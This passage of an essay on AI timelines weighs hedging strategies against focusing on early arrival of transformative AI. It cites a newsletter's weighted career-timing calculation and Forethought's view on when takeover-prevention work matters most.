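Many American proposals favour this kind of hedging. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid overregulation now while they build the ability to regulate competently later. They assume a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years, which someone might not accept during a long stall. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, recommends policies that add options and do well across as many timelines as possible. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting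 Stability*, prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes.

Keeping options open costs money in every branch. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a later RAND strategy in which the United States would do this by investing in AI safety, security and crisis plans. His main conclusion is that the strategy would take a lot of public money. Such spending is easy to defend in a short race, but after twenty years of flat capabilities a finance minister would have a strong argument for cutting it, and would be right to do so if there were a lasting ceiling.

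### The case for concentrating on early arrival

Some people think these choices deserve little attention now because effort does more good if transformative AI comes soon. A post in the newsletter Multiplier illustrates the argument with someone deciding whether to start a two-year master's degree in January 2027 or go straight into a policy job. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. With a single deadline at the end of 2033, she gets seven ordinary years of work without the degree or five years worth 1.4 ordinary years each with it, so the two options are equal.

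The post then replaces the deadline with the share of important decisions about AI that people will make in each period, using rough numbers from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The degree comes out ahead on those numbers, 63 to 60. But the post also weights each period by how much one person's effort can achieve.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Weight | Share after weighting |
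|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–32 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–36 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The degree now scores lower, at about 60 against 87. The weights reflect two arguments that the post credits to Greenblatt. The first is that few people are working on the problem now, whereas many more, including world leaders, would join during a long wait. The second is that work is easier to target at an early arrival, because we probably know which companies, countries and technical methods will be involved.

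If these weights are right, the period after 2036 deserves about an eighth of such a person's attention, and the difference between late arrival and a ceiling matters only within that eighth. According to the post, the weights may be "totally wrong" because they come from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey. With equal weights, the share would be 40%.

Forethought's research note weighs the same arguments and reaches a less certain conclusion. Longer waits give people time to build up money, staff and understanding. The note reports that the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At 10%, it would be about 17 times as large after thirty years, unless it died out or changed its values. Forethought concludes that work to prevent AI takeover probably achieves most if arrival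 is two to ten years away. Within that range, it favours the early end for people who can start immediately and the late end for funders. Work on other parts of a good future, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, probably achieves most if arrival is more than ten years away.

Ord agrees, in an interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, that work aimed at early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but he wants a balanced portfolio. In his essay, he says the world does too little to hedge against early arrival, while people already working on AI risk may be doing too little to prepare for late arrival.

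The argument for focusing on early arrival is strongest for a safety researcher choosing her next project, because other people can cover the other futures. An education ministry can't specialise in that way. Whichever future it considers most important, it has to choose what to teach students who leave school in 2028 and could still be working in 2075.

Work on early arrival would also retain some value if AI came late, since the research community it builds could turn to other problems. Forethought warns that postponing all work on late arrival until early arrival looks unlikely would have a downside. A safety community in China, for example, would probably take a long time to build, so people who want one by 2045 have a reason to start well before they know whether a stall is coming.
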